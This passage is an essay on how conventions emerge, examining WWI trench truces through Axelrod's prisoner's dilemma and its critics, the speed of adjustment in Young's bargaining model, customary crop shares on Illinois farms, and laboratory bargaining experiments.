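Axelrod's main historical case comes from the First World War, when British, French and German soldiers often avoided harming each other between major battles, a practice they called "live and let live". Nearly everything that game theorists know about it comes from *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, a 1980 book by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. Ashworth used diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division, and a smaller number of French and German accounts.

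The truces were common but not typical. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) cites Ashworth's estimate that they existed about a quarter of the time. Some covered only mealtimes or certain places, while others stopped nearly all serious fighting. Yvonne Chiu writes in *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* (Institute for Advanced Study) that they lasted from a few minutes to several months. In some trenches, soldiers kept dairy cows, grew vegetables and had pianos.

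In Axelrod's analysis, the players were the opposing battalions, each of about 1,000 men and usually 100 to 400 yards apart. A battalion was large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for its stretch of front, and small enough to control its own men. Each could shoot to kill or deliberately avoid doing damage. Axelrod argued that the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma and that cooperation became possible because the same units faced each other for long periods. The generals had different payoffs, as the Allied command expected Germany to run out of men first and so thought equal losses favoured its side.

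The chapter on the trenches opens a part of Axelrod's book titled "Cooperation Without Friendship or Foresight", but the title suits the part's other chapter, on biology, much better. Axelrod himself concludes that the soldiers' strategies came from "deliberate rather than blind adaptation". This is truer of some stages of the truces than of others.

### How the truces began

The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody, but after the lines stopped moving in late 1914, some truces began by accident. Both sides fetched their food after dark, so both were quiet at the same hour. A British non-commissioned officer noted that after a couple of quiet nights, the ration parties became careless and laughed and talked on their way back. He guessed that the Germans were busy with their own rations, but his men seem to have relaxed just because nothing had happened to them. This is the closest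 match in the evidence from the trenches to Nash's account, in which participants learn from experience which actions are safe.

Heavy rain had a similar effect. It made serious attacks almost impossible, so both sides stopped shooting, and sometimes the quiet continued after the weather improved. Bad weather changed everyone's behaviour at once, so it could start a truce in days, whereas Young's model involves a long wait for a run of mistakes.

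Other truces were deliberate. According to Chiu's article for the Institute for Advanced Study, about 100,000 British and German soldiers took part in the Christmas truces of 1914. In some places they met between the lines to exchange food and gifts. In the following months, soldiers occasionally arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one sector, snipers on both sides left each other alone between eight and nine in the morning and did not fire at places marked with a flag.

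These men bargained openly, so their commanders could easily stop them. The army court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken agreements became rare. Only the truces that headquarters could not detect survived. Alchian's argument about selection fits this quite well, except that selection acted on the truces rather than the soldiers. A battalion with a bad strategy lost more men, but replacements usually kept it in existence.

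Soldiers who could no longer talk to the enemy relied on limits both sides would recognise, such as mealtimes, much as Schelling's theory of tacit bargaining suggests. By the summer of 1915, some of them were clearly predicting retaliation. One explained that his side could easily have shelled the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts. They left it alone because the Germans would have stopped British rations in return.

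Axelrod also thinks that units copied successful truces from neighbouring sectors. This is plausible, since men could hear whether the next sector was quiet. But he says only that the strategies "must have been" the result of trial and error and imitation, and he quotes nobody who describes copying a neighbour. The evidence for accident and calculation is better than that for imitation between sectors.

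### Threats and rituals

Once a truce existed, each side deliberately showed that it could still do harm. German snipers fired at the same spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners placed a few accurate shots. These displays would have been pointless unless each side expected the enemy to draw conclusions from them about the future.

In practice, breaches often met with a heavier response. One British officer wrote that his unit rarely used rifle grenades because "three for every one of ours come back". Tit for tat would have returned only one. If both sides had followed a three-for-one rule mechanically, a single grenade would have led to 3, then 9, then 27. Axelrod suggests that this rarely happened because the side that started it noticed the stronger reply and did not escalate further, and because many shots missed. If so, the two sides must have roughly agreed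 on who had started it and on what counted as a punishment rather than a new attack.

Northcott and Alexandrova add that breaches were common, whereas there would have been none if both sides had played tit for tat. Tit for tat is also unrelated to some of the customs that made the truces last, the best known of which is ritual shelling. A German soldier recalled that the British fired an "evening gun" at the same target punctually at seven o'clock. Some of his comrades crawled out just beforehand to watch the shell burst. A British colonel worked out the German timetable within a day or two and walked about safely between shells, which alarmed visiting staff officers.

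Soldiers kept the peace while appearing to fight. Their ritual shelling looked like aggression to headquarters, but the enemy could recognise it as peaceful. Opposing patrols pretended not to see each other. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. To invent these tricks, soldiers had to predict what their own commanders would infer as well as what the enemy would do.

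Calculation alone does not explain all of the restraint. When a salvo from the German side interrupted a friendly encounter with a Saxon unit, a Saxon soldier climbed onto the parapet, apologised, said he hoped nobody was hurt and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod takes this as a sign that cooperation had changed the men's preferences, so that they cared what happened to each other. Men who felt this way would have had a reason to hold their fire even if they did not fear retaliation.

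### Handing over the custom

A battalion changed places with the one behind it about every eight days, and larger units moved at longer intervals. Truces could survive these changes because the departing men explained the local understanding to their replacements, who had no experience of the enemy opposite. One experienced soldier told a newcomer that the German was not a bad fellow and added, "You leave 'im alone; 'e'll leave you alone."

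Individuals needed the least foresight at this stage. A newcomer could do as he was told without having seen a reprisal, and the truce could last much longer than any soldier's time in the sector. But even this short piece of advice contains a prediction about how the enemy will respond, so soldiers passed on an understanding of retaliation along with the habit of restraint.

Binmore thinks that tit for tat cannot explain the trench truces, because the two sides did not begin by being nice to each other. That is true of the first truces in 1914, which came after months of killing. A strategy like tat for tit, under which cooperation begins after a clash, describes them better. Units that later took over a quiet sector did begin by cooperating, but because their predecessors told them to.

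The sources probably exaggerate how much the average soldier understood. They come from men who wrote letters, diaries and memoirs, and who were therefore more likely than others to reflect on what they were doing. A man who went along with a truce only because everyone else did would have had little to write about. The documents can show that many soldiers understood the logic of retaliation, but not that every truce depended on such men.

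### How raids ended the truces

The three high commands all opposed the truces, but between battles they could not tell who was shooting to kill. Raids gave them a way to check. Parties of 10 to 200 men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the men in it. A successful raid produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties, so raids were very hard to fake.

Hundreds of small raids left the raided units unsure whether more attacks would follow, and the raiders unsure when or where revenge would come. Headquarters also ordered the retaliatory raids and decided their size, so the men could no longer let a quarrel die down. Deaths in raids made many soldiers want revenge for its own sake.

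The British command introduced raids to show the French that the British were doing their share, and because it thought raids would improve morale and wear down the enemy. The raids ended the truces, which the command had not planned. Axelrod concludes that the generals destroyed the system without quite realising what they were doing.

The soldiers understood it much better. According to Northcott and Alexandrova, many of them foresaw, even before the policy began, that frequent raids would make truces impossible. Ashworth found a short story by one soldier in which a British unit is ordered to bring back a prisoner or a corpse. One of its men visits the Germans and offers them money and their stray dog in exchange for a volunteer. The Germans refuse, but offer the body of a man who has just died if the British will bury him decently. The unit reports a raid that never happened, and everyone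 is satisfied. The story is fiction, but its author clearly knew what headquarters could check and what both sides wanted to avoid.

Raids, tunnelling under enemy trenches, and friction between front-line troops and the rest of their own army all broke truces. Most of the front had no truce even before raiding became common.

### Did the soldiers face a prisoner's dilemma?

Axelrod's analysis assumes that a battalion would gain in the short run by shooting to kill, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if the generals ordered a major battle in that sector. The political scientist Joanne Gowa questioned this assumption in her review of the book, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986). The statistician Andrew Gelman also questioned it in *Methodology as ideology*, arguing that soldiers held their fire because doing so immediately reduced their own risk. In a post for Good Authority,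 Gelman drew on the same book by Ashworth that Axelrod had used and added that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot at all. *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, supported Gelman's argument.

A reader of Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* replied that Gelman had ignored repetition. The reader argued that soldiers in a single encounter would do best to shoot the enemy and go home to fame and money, and that they held back only because they expected to face the same enemy for months. Gelman answered that even in a single encounter, a soldier had no personal incentive to risk his life by shooting.

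Gelman's argument is the stronger one for individual soldiers. A soldier who shot an enemy put himself in danger and made very little difference to a future battle. But Axelrod's players were battalions, and a battalion that steadily wore down its opponents might have benefited later. That benefit was uncertain, because the enemy could replace its losses and another unit might be holding the sector by the time of the battle.

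The two sides also differ over what counts as a single move. Shooting was dangerous largely because the enemy shot back. If the return fire counts as part of the same move, holding fire was the best choice from the start and there was no dilemma, but if it counts as the next move, shooting brought an immediate gain and a larger loss later, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Either description is reasonable when the reply comes within seconds.

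A third possibility is that each side prefers to hold its fire as long as the other does, but to fight back if the other shoots to kill.

| Game | Best choice if the enemy holds fire | Best choice if the enemy shoots to kill | What a truce requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Axelrod) | Shoot | Shoot | Expected retaliation |
| Coordination game | Hold fire | Shoot | A period of quiet on both sides |
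| No dilemma (Gelman) | Hold fire | Hold fire | Commanders who cannot force men to shoot |

The coordination game fits the truces that began with meals or rain, since a few days of accidental quiet would be enough to establish a truce. It also allows for sectors where the fighting never stopped. If Gelman's version held everywhere, there should have been truces wherever the generals could not prevent them. Ashworth's explanation relies on differences between units. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units had different attitudes and incentives, so the game probably varied along the front.

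Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that Ashworth's history explains the truces and that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to it. Their conclusion matters beyond this case because they regard Axelrod's study as the most famous detailed application of the game to real events, and perhaps the best. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, similarly finds practically no successful empirical applications of simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The claim that the game adds nothing seems a little too strong, because the theory of repeated games does explain why long contact between the same units made truces easier to sustain, even if the soldiers already knew this. But the folk theorem allows both truces and constant fighting, so it cannot explain why only a quarter of the front was quiet.

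If Gelman is right, the truces needed less foresight than Axelrod's analysis implies. Soldiers only had to notice that shooting drew return fire, which even naive learners could do. In that case, the truces show that people can learn from experience to leave each other alone when that is safer, but not that experience alone can overcome a prisoner's dilemma.

The artillery is the hardest case for Gelman's explanation. Guns were much less exposed to retaliation than trenches, so immediate safety does not explain why gunners held their fire. The infantry had to persuade them. Soldiers gave spare delicacies to the artillery's forward observers, and often greeted a new observer by saying they hoped he wasn't going to start trouble. They also persuaded their own gunners to answer enemy shelling by shelling the enemy's infantry, which worked better than aiming at guns that were hard to reach. The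 infantrymen could have learned by trial and error that this worked, but they were counting on the shells to frighten the enemy's infantry into making its own gunners stop.

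## Is adjustment fast enough to explain real contracts?

In Young's bargaining model, a convention changes through a run of rare mistakes, which can take longer to occur than any country has existed. A division that would become established only after billions of years does not explain the terms of today's contracts.

Suppose a population leaves a convention only if k particular people make a mistake in the same round, each independently with probability e. The chance of this in any given round is e^k, so the average wait is 1/e^k rounds.

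| Mistakes needed | Wait if people err 5% of the time | Wait if people err 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 10 billion |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 10²⁰ |
| 25 | 3 × 10³² | 10⁵⁰ |

Many different groups of people could usually make the necessary mistakes, which shortens the wait, but in a large population the wait is still too long. In Nash's contract example, column players may abandon b–β once a quarter of the row players choose a by mistake. If people err 5% of the time, at least two of eight row players will do so about once every 17 rounds, but at least 25 of 100 will do so only about once every 55 billion rounds, which at one contract a year is four times the age of the universe.

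### What shortens the wait

In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), the economist Glenn Ellison found that adjustment can be fast if people deal only with their neighbours. People in his model choose between two options, respond to what others did last, and occasionally make mistakes. When everyone in a large population meets everyone else, history largely determines what they do. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that when people sit in a circle and deal only with those nearby, an option can spread from a small cluster if it is the best choice for anyone who sees half their neighbours using it. The speed of adjustment then does not depend on the size of the population.

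Suppose the row and column players of the contract example alternate around a circle, and everyone signs b–β. One row player chooses a by mistake. The column players on either side each see a from one neighbour and b from the other. Half is more than the quarter they need, so both switch to α if they revise before the row player changes back. The next row players then see α on one side, which is more than the 3/8 they need, and they switch to a, so one mistake is enough instead of 25. A single mistake in the opposite direction does not spread, because half of each neighbour's contacts still use a–α.

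Farms lie on a plane rather than a circle. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) describes a grid on which people adopt a new option once two of their four neighbours have it. A block of adopters grows into a rectangle and stops, but one mistake next to its edge can add a whole row. Mistakes also shrink the block, so it keeps growing only if it starts large enough. Montanari and Saberi proved that the time the new option takes to spread does not grow with the population on networks like this, where all links are short. On random networks, and on local networks with enough long-distance links, it can grow exponentially. They assumed that mistakes are extremely rare, so even in their fast cases the first mistake can take a long time to happen.

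Small samples also speed up adjustment. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) describes a result by Sandholm for large populations in which everyone can meet everyone. Suppose each person looks at two others and adopts the new option if at least one of them uses it. If a share p of the population uses it now, the next share is 1 − (1 − p)², which is larger than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. Starting from 5%, the share rises to 10%, 19%, 34%, 56%, 81% and 96% over six rounds.

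Kreindler and Young's own result applies when mistakes are fairly common. It assumes that people see what the whole population does and make a mistake less often the more payoff it would lose them. Above a critical error rate, the expected wait stays below a fixed limit, however large the population is. If people try the new option about 12% of the time when nobody else uses it, any advantage over the old one is enough to guarantee such a limit. If they try it only 5% of the time, its payoff has to be about 75% higher than the old one's. The change then takes roughly 20 to 50 decisions per person. An error rate of 5% is realistic, since subjects in the experiments on best replies deviated in roughly 4% to 10% of their choices.

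None of these results fits a contested contract very well. They all require an option that people on both sides would choose if half their contacts did, or one that makes both sides better off. Suppose landlords and tenants get 50 each under the current contract, and an alternative would give landlords 60 and tenants 40. If disagreement pays nothing, a landlord prefers to propose the new contract once 45% of tenants do, but a tenant prefers it only once 56% of landlords do. A tenant with two neighboring landlords therefore accepts the new contract only if both insist on it. If only one does, the contract stops spreading there until somebody makes another mistake. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) cites simulations in which bottlenecks in a network similarly kept imitators from reaching one of the conventions.

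Adjacent neighbourhoods can therefore get stuck with different contracts. Adjustment here is slower than in the theorems, but the pattern resembles what economists have found on farms.

### Crop shares in Illinois

Under a crop-share lease, a tenant works a landowner's farm and the two divide the harvest in fixed proportions. In Illinois the tenant supplies the machinery, and the lease also specifies who pays for seed and fertiliser. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) analysed a 1995 survey of tenants' lease terms, conducted by the state's agricultural extension service. Of 1,704 replies, 935 concerned crop-share leases and most of the rest cash rents.

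In principle the parties could agree on any percentage, and on a different one for each crop. In practice almost all of them applied the same share to corn, soybeans and wheat, and more than 90% of tenants received either a half or two thirds. Which they received depended mainly on where they farmed:

| Tenant's share | North (781 farms) | South (142 farms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94.8% | 14.0% |
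| 3/5 | 2.3% | 31.0% |
| 2/3 | 1.7% | 53.5% |

The boundary roughly follows the southern limit of the last major glaciation. North of it the land is flatter and on average more productive. But soil varies so much within each region that the best farms in a county are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, and northern landlords and tenants used the even split on nearly all farms, good and bad. Where farms in the two regions had equally good soil, the southern tenant usually received the larger share.

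Standard contract theory does not predict this. In it, the landlord offers terms that leave the tenant with just what he could earn elsewhere. Better land yields more for the same work, so the tenant's share should vary from farm to farm, falling as the soil improves. Under one common assumption about production, the share stays constant, but tenants should then put much more labour into better land, and Young and Burke found that they don't.

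### A model of local custom

Young and Burke proposed instead that landlords also care about what their neighbours do. Each landlord renegotiates from time to time and chooses among the contracts the tenant would accept. The landlord is more likely to choose a contract that brings in more money, uses a simple fraction, or is already common nearby. If one ignores the appeal of simple fractions, the long-run probability of any pattern of contracts rises with

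total rent to landlords + γ × (number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract),

where γ measures how much landlords value conformity.

They illustrated this with an imaginary state of 200 farms. The north has soils worth 85 and 70 per acre, the south has soils worth 70 and 60, and tenants must earn at least 32 per acre. If landlords ignore their neighbours, tenants get 40% on the best soil, 50% on the middle soil and 60% on the poorest. If landlords have a moderate preference for conforming, the usual tenant's share becomes 50% in the north and 60% in the south.

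A stronger taste for conformity makes each region more uniform but does not merge the two customs. A single custom would have to be 60%, since tenants on the poorest soil would otherwise earn less than 32. Northern landlords would lose 7 or 8.5 an acre by adopting it. Keeping two customs hurts only the farms along the border, which are a small fraction of the total in a large state.

| | Standard theory | Custom model | Illinois in 1995 |
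|---|---|---|---|
| Shares within a region | Vary with each farm's soil | Nearly uniform | Nearly uniform in the north, three common shares in the south |
| Equal soils in different regions | Similar shares | Different shares | Different shares |
| Change between regions | Follows the soil | A jump, with mixed terms near the border | A jump |
| Change over time | Follows wages and productivity | Long stability, occasional shifts | Unknown |

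The model fits the map better, but it differs from Nash's mass-action interpretation because its landlords must predict which offers a tenant will refuse, and they value conformity for its own sake. In Young's earlier bargaining model, people follow a convention only because those who depart from it fail to reach agreement.

We also learn little about speed from the simulation. Young and Burke showed the pattern after 1,000 periods, and in their model a farm renegotiates about once per period. With annual leases that would be a thousand years, although the customs may have formed much sooner. Replacing an established custom could take longer still. Suppose a northern landlord has middling soil and eight neighbours who all give their tenants 60%. With the moderate taste for conformity used in the simulation, the landlord switches to an even split in about 3% of renegotiations, compared with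 about one in 90,000 with the stronger taste. We can't tell from the survey which figure is closer to the truth.

### Who gains from the custom

If the share does not adjust, tenants on good soil should earn more for the same work. Mary Burke tested this in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms* (2015), using accounts from thousands of Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994. She found that each extra point on a soil rating, which ran from 45 to 100, raised the tenant's net income by $0.56 an acre. On 500 acres, a tenant whose soil rated ten points higher earned an extra $2,800 a year, about 15% of what a typical tenant earned.

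These tenants may have been more skilled or worked harder, but they also kept half of any extra crop. To repay the landlord in full for the better soil, yields would have had to rise by about 2.1 bushels of corn per point of soil rating, twice the rate under standard farming. They actually rose by 0.94, slightly less than the 1.04 that agronomists had measured on test plots with fixed methods.

Burke also considered whether landlords pay more to keep good tenants from leaving. For this to explain the premium, finding a new tenant for a median-sized farm would have to cost at least $64,000, more than three times the tenant's yearly income from it. Incomes did not vary more on better soil, so the premium does not seem to compensate tenants for risk. Tenants may do landlords favours that the accounts omit, such as maintaining barns, but these would have to be valuable to explain the premium.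 Burke's own explanation is that both parties gain by avoiding a long negotiation that could sour their relationship.

### Incentives as a rival explanation

The most developed alternative comes from Allen and Lueck (2007), in *Customs and Incentives in Contracts*. A tenant who keeps only part of the crop has less reason to work hard. A tenant who does not own the land also has too little reason to look after the soil, and a larger share of the crop makes this worse. The best share balances the two problems. In their simplest case it is

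s = 1/2 + 1/(2m),

where m measures how much of the cost of wearing out the land the tenant escapes. When m is large, s is close to a half. With n inputs whose costs the parties do not share, the lower limit becomes (n − 1)/n, which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Land quality does not appear in the formula at all. The neat fractions do depend on convenient assumptions, among them that one can measure all inputs in units of equal cost.

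Young and Burke's best evidence concerns who pays for the inputs. In Illinois, landlords and tenants shared input costs 96% of the time in the north but only 33% of the time in the south. Cost sharing also varied with the tenant's share of the crop. In their own tables, 99% of tenants who received half the corn paid for half the seed, while 95% of those who received 3/5 or 2/3 paid for all of it.

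This accounts for much of the jump at the border, because the southern shares look much more generous than they are. Suppose an acre yields a crop worth $400 and needs $100 of seed, fertiliser and chemicals. A tenant who takes half of the crop and pays half of the costs keeps $150. A tenant who pays all the costs keeps $167 with two thirds of the crop, but only $140 with three fifths.

Allen and Lueck are less convincing about the uniformity within each region. Burke points out that in their model, shares cluster on simple fractions across different soils only if the best tenants end up on the best land, and the yield data show no evidence of this. Their lower limit of one half for the tenant's share holds in nearly all their North American data, but not everywhere. Young and Burke cite a survey of rice farmers in West Bengal in which tenants also commonly received a third, and John Stuart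 Mill reported that landlords near Naples took two thirds.

Cash rents are harder to explain by custom. In Nebraska and South Dakota in 1986, three shares covered 94% of the crop-share leases for row crops. Cash leases used 140 different rents, and the most common appeared in only about 8% of the cash leases. If landlords and tenants kept to customary shares only to avoid haggling, we would expect them to keep to customary rents too. Allen and Lueck reply that a share needs less adjustment because both parties' incomes rise and fall with the crop, while a rent in dollars stays fixed until somebody changes it.

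### Round numbers, advisers, imitation and side payments

Focal points probably explain why the shares are simple fractions, but not why neighbours choose the same one. If simplicity were all that mattered, a northern landlord with poor soil could offer 3/5 and one with good soil could offer 1/2, and a single county would contain a mixture.

Advice could produce the same uniformity without any learning by the parties. The extension service ran the 1995 survey to advise farmers better, and professional managers handle many farms. Allen and Lueck cite a similar pattern among estate agents, who received a 6% commission in 88% of contracts in Los Angeles in 1978–79, whatever the house was worth. Agents see far more sales than their clients do, so agents presumably keep that custom going. None of the Illinois studies measures the influence of advisers. The border's position suggests that any advice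 took account of regional soils, but it does not rule advice out.

Deliberate imitation would be closer to the mass-action reading, especially if landlords copied terms that had worked for their neighbours. The survey identifies farms only by county, so Young and Burke could not test whether a farm's closest neighbours influenced its contract. They offered their rule for choosing contracts as a reasonable assumption. Burke suggests that landlords and tenants have a more calculating motive, accepting the usual terms to show that they will be easy to deal with.

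In theory, tenants on better land could offset a uniform crop share by making side payments to the landlord. In 1995 crop-share leases generally involved no cash payments, and Burke subtracted any that were recorded before calculating tenants' incomes. Leases that combine a crop share with cash payments have since become a recognised but still uncommon type.

### Thirty years later

In a survey of Illinois farm managers by Gary Schnitkey and Juo-Han Tsay, half was still the typical share in the northern and central parts of the state (AgriNews, 2026). Traditional crop-share leases made up 27% of all leases, up from 21% a year earlier. In another 4%, the tenant shared the crop and also paid the landlord a supplement, expected to average $27 an acre. That is about 3.4% of the value of the harvest on a field yielding 200 bushels of corn an acre at $3.95 a bushel, the price managers expected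 for the 2025 crop (AgriNews, 2025). The supplement therefore has the same effect as cutting the tenant's share from 50% to just under 47%, but the lease still specifies the customary half.

Cash rents were far more flexible. Managers expected excellent land to rent for $374 an acre in 2026 and fair land for $209. The rent on nearly a third of cash leases had changed from the year before.

Crop-share leases of all kinds now make up about a third of the total, compared with 55% in 1995. The two surveys covered different people, so the difference is not an exact measure of the trend. But it suggests that landlords and tenants who are unhappy with the customary share tend to switch to another type of lease instead of negotiating a different fraction. Young's model doesn't allow this, since everyone in it keeps bargaining over the same surplus. The recent figures support the view that the even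 split is durable, but they don't show whether neighbours, incentives or advisers maintain it.

### What one survey can show

A survey from a single year can show that contracts cluster, that the clusters have borders and that the terms do not vary with the soil. These facts count against any theory in which each pair works out its own best share, but they cannot show how the clusters formed. The 1995 map could look the same whether early settlers brought the shares with them, an adviser recommended them, or farmers reached them by trial and error.

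One survey also cannot show how long the process took. Kreindler and Young found that their simpler game took 20 to 50 decisions per person. That would be 20 to 50 years if the parties reconsidered the share annually. But the average crop-share tenancy in the 1995 survey had lasted 14 years, so if the parties reconsidered the share only when the tenant changed, the same number of decisions would take 280 to 700 years, longer than Illinois has been a state (since 1818). Adjustment could therefore have been fast enough if people revised often, made fairly frequent mistakes and mainly watched those nearby, but nobody has measured these behaviors for the period when the customs formed.

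To test the process itself, researchers would need to follow the same farms over time and record which contract each adopted, when, and what its neighbours were using. Young and Burke note that economists could use such histories to estimate their model directly. Researchers would also want to see a custom change. Allen and Lueck mention a historical study of vineyards in Catalonia, where tenants' shares fell in the nineteenth century after landlords began to pay part of the costs. That change looks like a response to the new terms, and we don't need a run of mistakes to explain it.

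## Do people in laboratories learn their way to a bargain?

In a laboratory, experimenters can record every choice from the start, a record that the Illinois leases lack. They can also approximate Nash's setting by having strangers play the same bargaining game many times and learn from the results. In most of these experiments, behaviour settled within a single session, sometimes on terms that gave one side much more than the other.

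Agreement is easiest when nobody cares which convention wins. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli asked people online to name a pictured face and paid two partners if they typed the same name. Each person saw only the current partner's answer. When anyone in the group could meet anyone else, one name took over, although nobody could see the whole group or had been asked to get it to agree. When people met only a few fixed neighbours, several local names survived side by side. In a 2018 follow-up with two colleagues, Centola and Baronchelli planted people who insisted on a new name, and groups tended to switch once about a quarter of their members were planted. In a bargain, unlike in these experiments, somebody gets less money under one convention than under another.

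### Dividing a dollar

In *On the Origin of Convention* (1995), Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues studied contract games with 172 students at Texas A&M University. Two students, matched at random, each claimed 60, 50 or 40 cents of a dollar. They knew everyone's payoffs but learned only the results of their own meetings.

In each of two sessions, seven row players met seven column players for 45 rounds, and a pair earned nothing unless their claims added up to a dollar. Most students claimed 50 cents from the beginning, and in the last five rounds all 70 pairs did. They seem to have brought this convention with them, so these sessions provide little evidence about learning.

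In the other twelve sessions, Van Huyck and colleagues changed one thing. A student who claimed 60 now received 30 cents if the claims did not fit together. The table gives a student's own payoff in cents:

| Own claim | Other claims 60 | Other claims 50 | Other claims 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Claiming 50 now pays best only if more than 60% of the people one might meet also claim 50. During the first five rounds, no more than 40% of either side did so in any session. By the end, claims of 50 had disappeared from eleven of the twelve sessions.

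In four of these sessions, eight students all met one another, and they ended in a mixture like Skyrms's greedy and modest people. About three quarters of their final claims were for 60 and the rest were for 40. They earned about 35 cents a round, whereas an equal split would have given them 50.

In the remaining eight sessions, row players met only column players. A convention emerged in five of them, with column players taking 60 and row players 40, although both sides faced the same possible payoffs. No convention lasted to the end of the other three, two of which ran for 45 rounds and one for 70.

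Van Huyck and colleagues used the replicator dynamics to predict a convention from the first five rounds of each session. The prediction was right in all five sessions where a convention formed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the prediction favoured the column players in seven of the eight sessions, and always guessing "column players" would have been right just as often. They also acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish the replicator dynamics from several other adjustment rules.

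The disadvantaged side did not give in completely. In three of the five sessions with a convention, every column player claimed 60 throughout the last five rounds, so a row player would have earned 40 cents by conceding. About a quarter of the row players' claims in those rounds were still for 60, which earned 30 cents. These students may have been holding out for better terms, or they may have liked having the 30 cents guaranteed. The conflict cost both sides money, and even the favoured side averaged 50 cents a round in only one session.

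### The same people in one population and in two

The row and column labels may have encouraged the students to think of themselves as two teams. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ruled this out by not telling people which kind of population they were in. Their game was Hawk–Dove, which comes from the study of animal contests. Two doves get 9 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 3. Two hawks get nothing.

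If a share s of a player's opponents are hawks, playing hawk earns 15 − 15s on average and playing dove earns 9 − 6s. These are equal when s is 2/3, so a single population should settle with two thirds of its members playing hawk. Two populations that meet only each other should instead end up with one population playing hawk and the other dove, just as landlords and tenants would separate into greedy and modest.

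Oprea and colleagues ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The students could switch between hawk and dove at any time, and their screens showed their own earnings and their opponents' average choice and earnings. In ten of the periods, each student played against everyone else in the session, and in the other ten, only against the other half of the group. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students weren't told which was in force or when it changed. Half the sessions began with one arrangement and half with the other.

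| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of hawks | 67% | 100% on one side, 0% on the other |
| Gap between the two halves of the room at the end | 23 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| Earnings at the end, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

When everyone was in a single population, the share of hawks came close to two thirds within a few seconds and stayed there. The gap of 23 points is about what chance would produce in groups this small. When the room was split into two populations, their shares of hawks moved steadily apart but had not separated completely after two minutes. The two populations wasted less than the single one, but one earned far more than the other.

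Nobody could have planned this separation by deciding which half of the room should give way, because nobody knew that the halves mattered. The separation is probably the best laboratory evidence that adjustment alone can produce an unequal bargain.

Separation also depends on giving people enough time. Oprea and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Friedman in which two populations played Hawk–Dove games for only 10 to 16 rounds. The populations came within one player of the predicted separation in just 14% of cases.

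The computer assigned everyone a random action at the start of each period, so the experiment could test whether the starting point matters. Sometimes more than two thirds of one side started as hawks while less than two thirds of the other did. If the side with this advantage had also been more hawkish at the end of the previous period, it came out ahead again about 90% of the time. If it had been less hawkish, each side was about equally likely to come out ahead. When neither side started with this advantage, the previous result usually returned. Both the starting point and the previous period therefore mattered, although some of the persistence may have come from one side having more aggressive members.

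The two sides in this experiment were equally strong. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq made one population stronger than the other, which reduced the weaker side's losses in a clash. They conclude that inequality between the sides need not make coordination failures worse.

### Training groups towards different divisions

Experimenters can test the effect of the starting point more directly by choosing it themselves. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) did this in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, where 252 students at the University of Michigan played Nash's smoothed demand game in 21 groups of 12. The students bargained for lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning $10. They switched between two roles and could get at most 10 tickets in the first and 5 in the second. Claims slightly beyond the limit could still succeed, but the further over they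 went, the lower the probability.

Each student first played ten practice games against computer opponents, whose claims gradually approached one of four divisions. Students then played 40 games against other members of their group, with a new partner every time. Before each claim, they saw the last claim made by each of their possible partners. In 16 of the groups, a marker also showed how many tickets a claim would earn on average if those partners repeated their last claims.

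| Training target | Tickets in the two roles | Distance from target in the first real games | Distance after 40 real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 and 4.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.8 and 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 8.4 and 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Largest total | 9.9 and 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each distance is the number of tickets between the target and the average of the groups' median claims. All the training worked to some extent, but groups trained on equal gains or on the largest total soon moved away from those targets.

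The shape of the surplus explains why equality did not last. Starting from 4.1 each, the player in the first role can gain nearly four tickets for every ticket the player in the second gives up. Against the computer opponents at the end of the equal-gains training, the most profitable claims were 4.6 in the first role and 4.0 in the second. People who responded to these incentives made the claims slightly less equal, which made the best replies more unequal still.

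Nash's smoothing argument suggests that every group should end near his solution. But students could only claim multiples of a tenth of a ticket, which left twelve equilibria, ranging from 6.3 and 3.6 to 9.3 and 2.5. Nearly all the groups finished very close to one of them. In the first real games, a typical group's median players could have gained about half a ticket by changing their claim, but by the last games they could have gained only about 0.03 of a ticket, worth a third of a cent.

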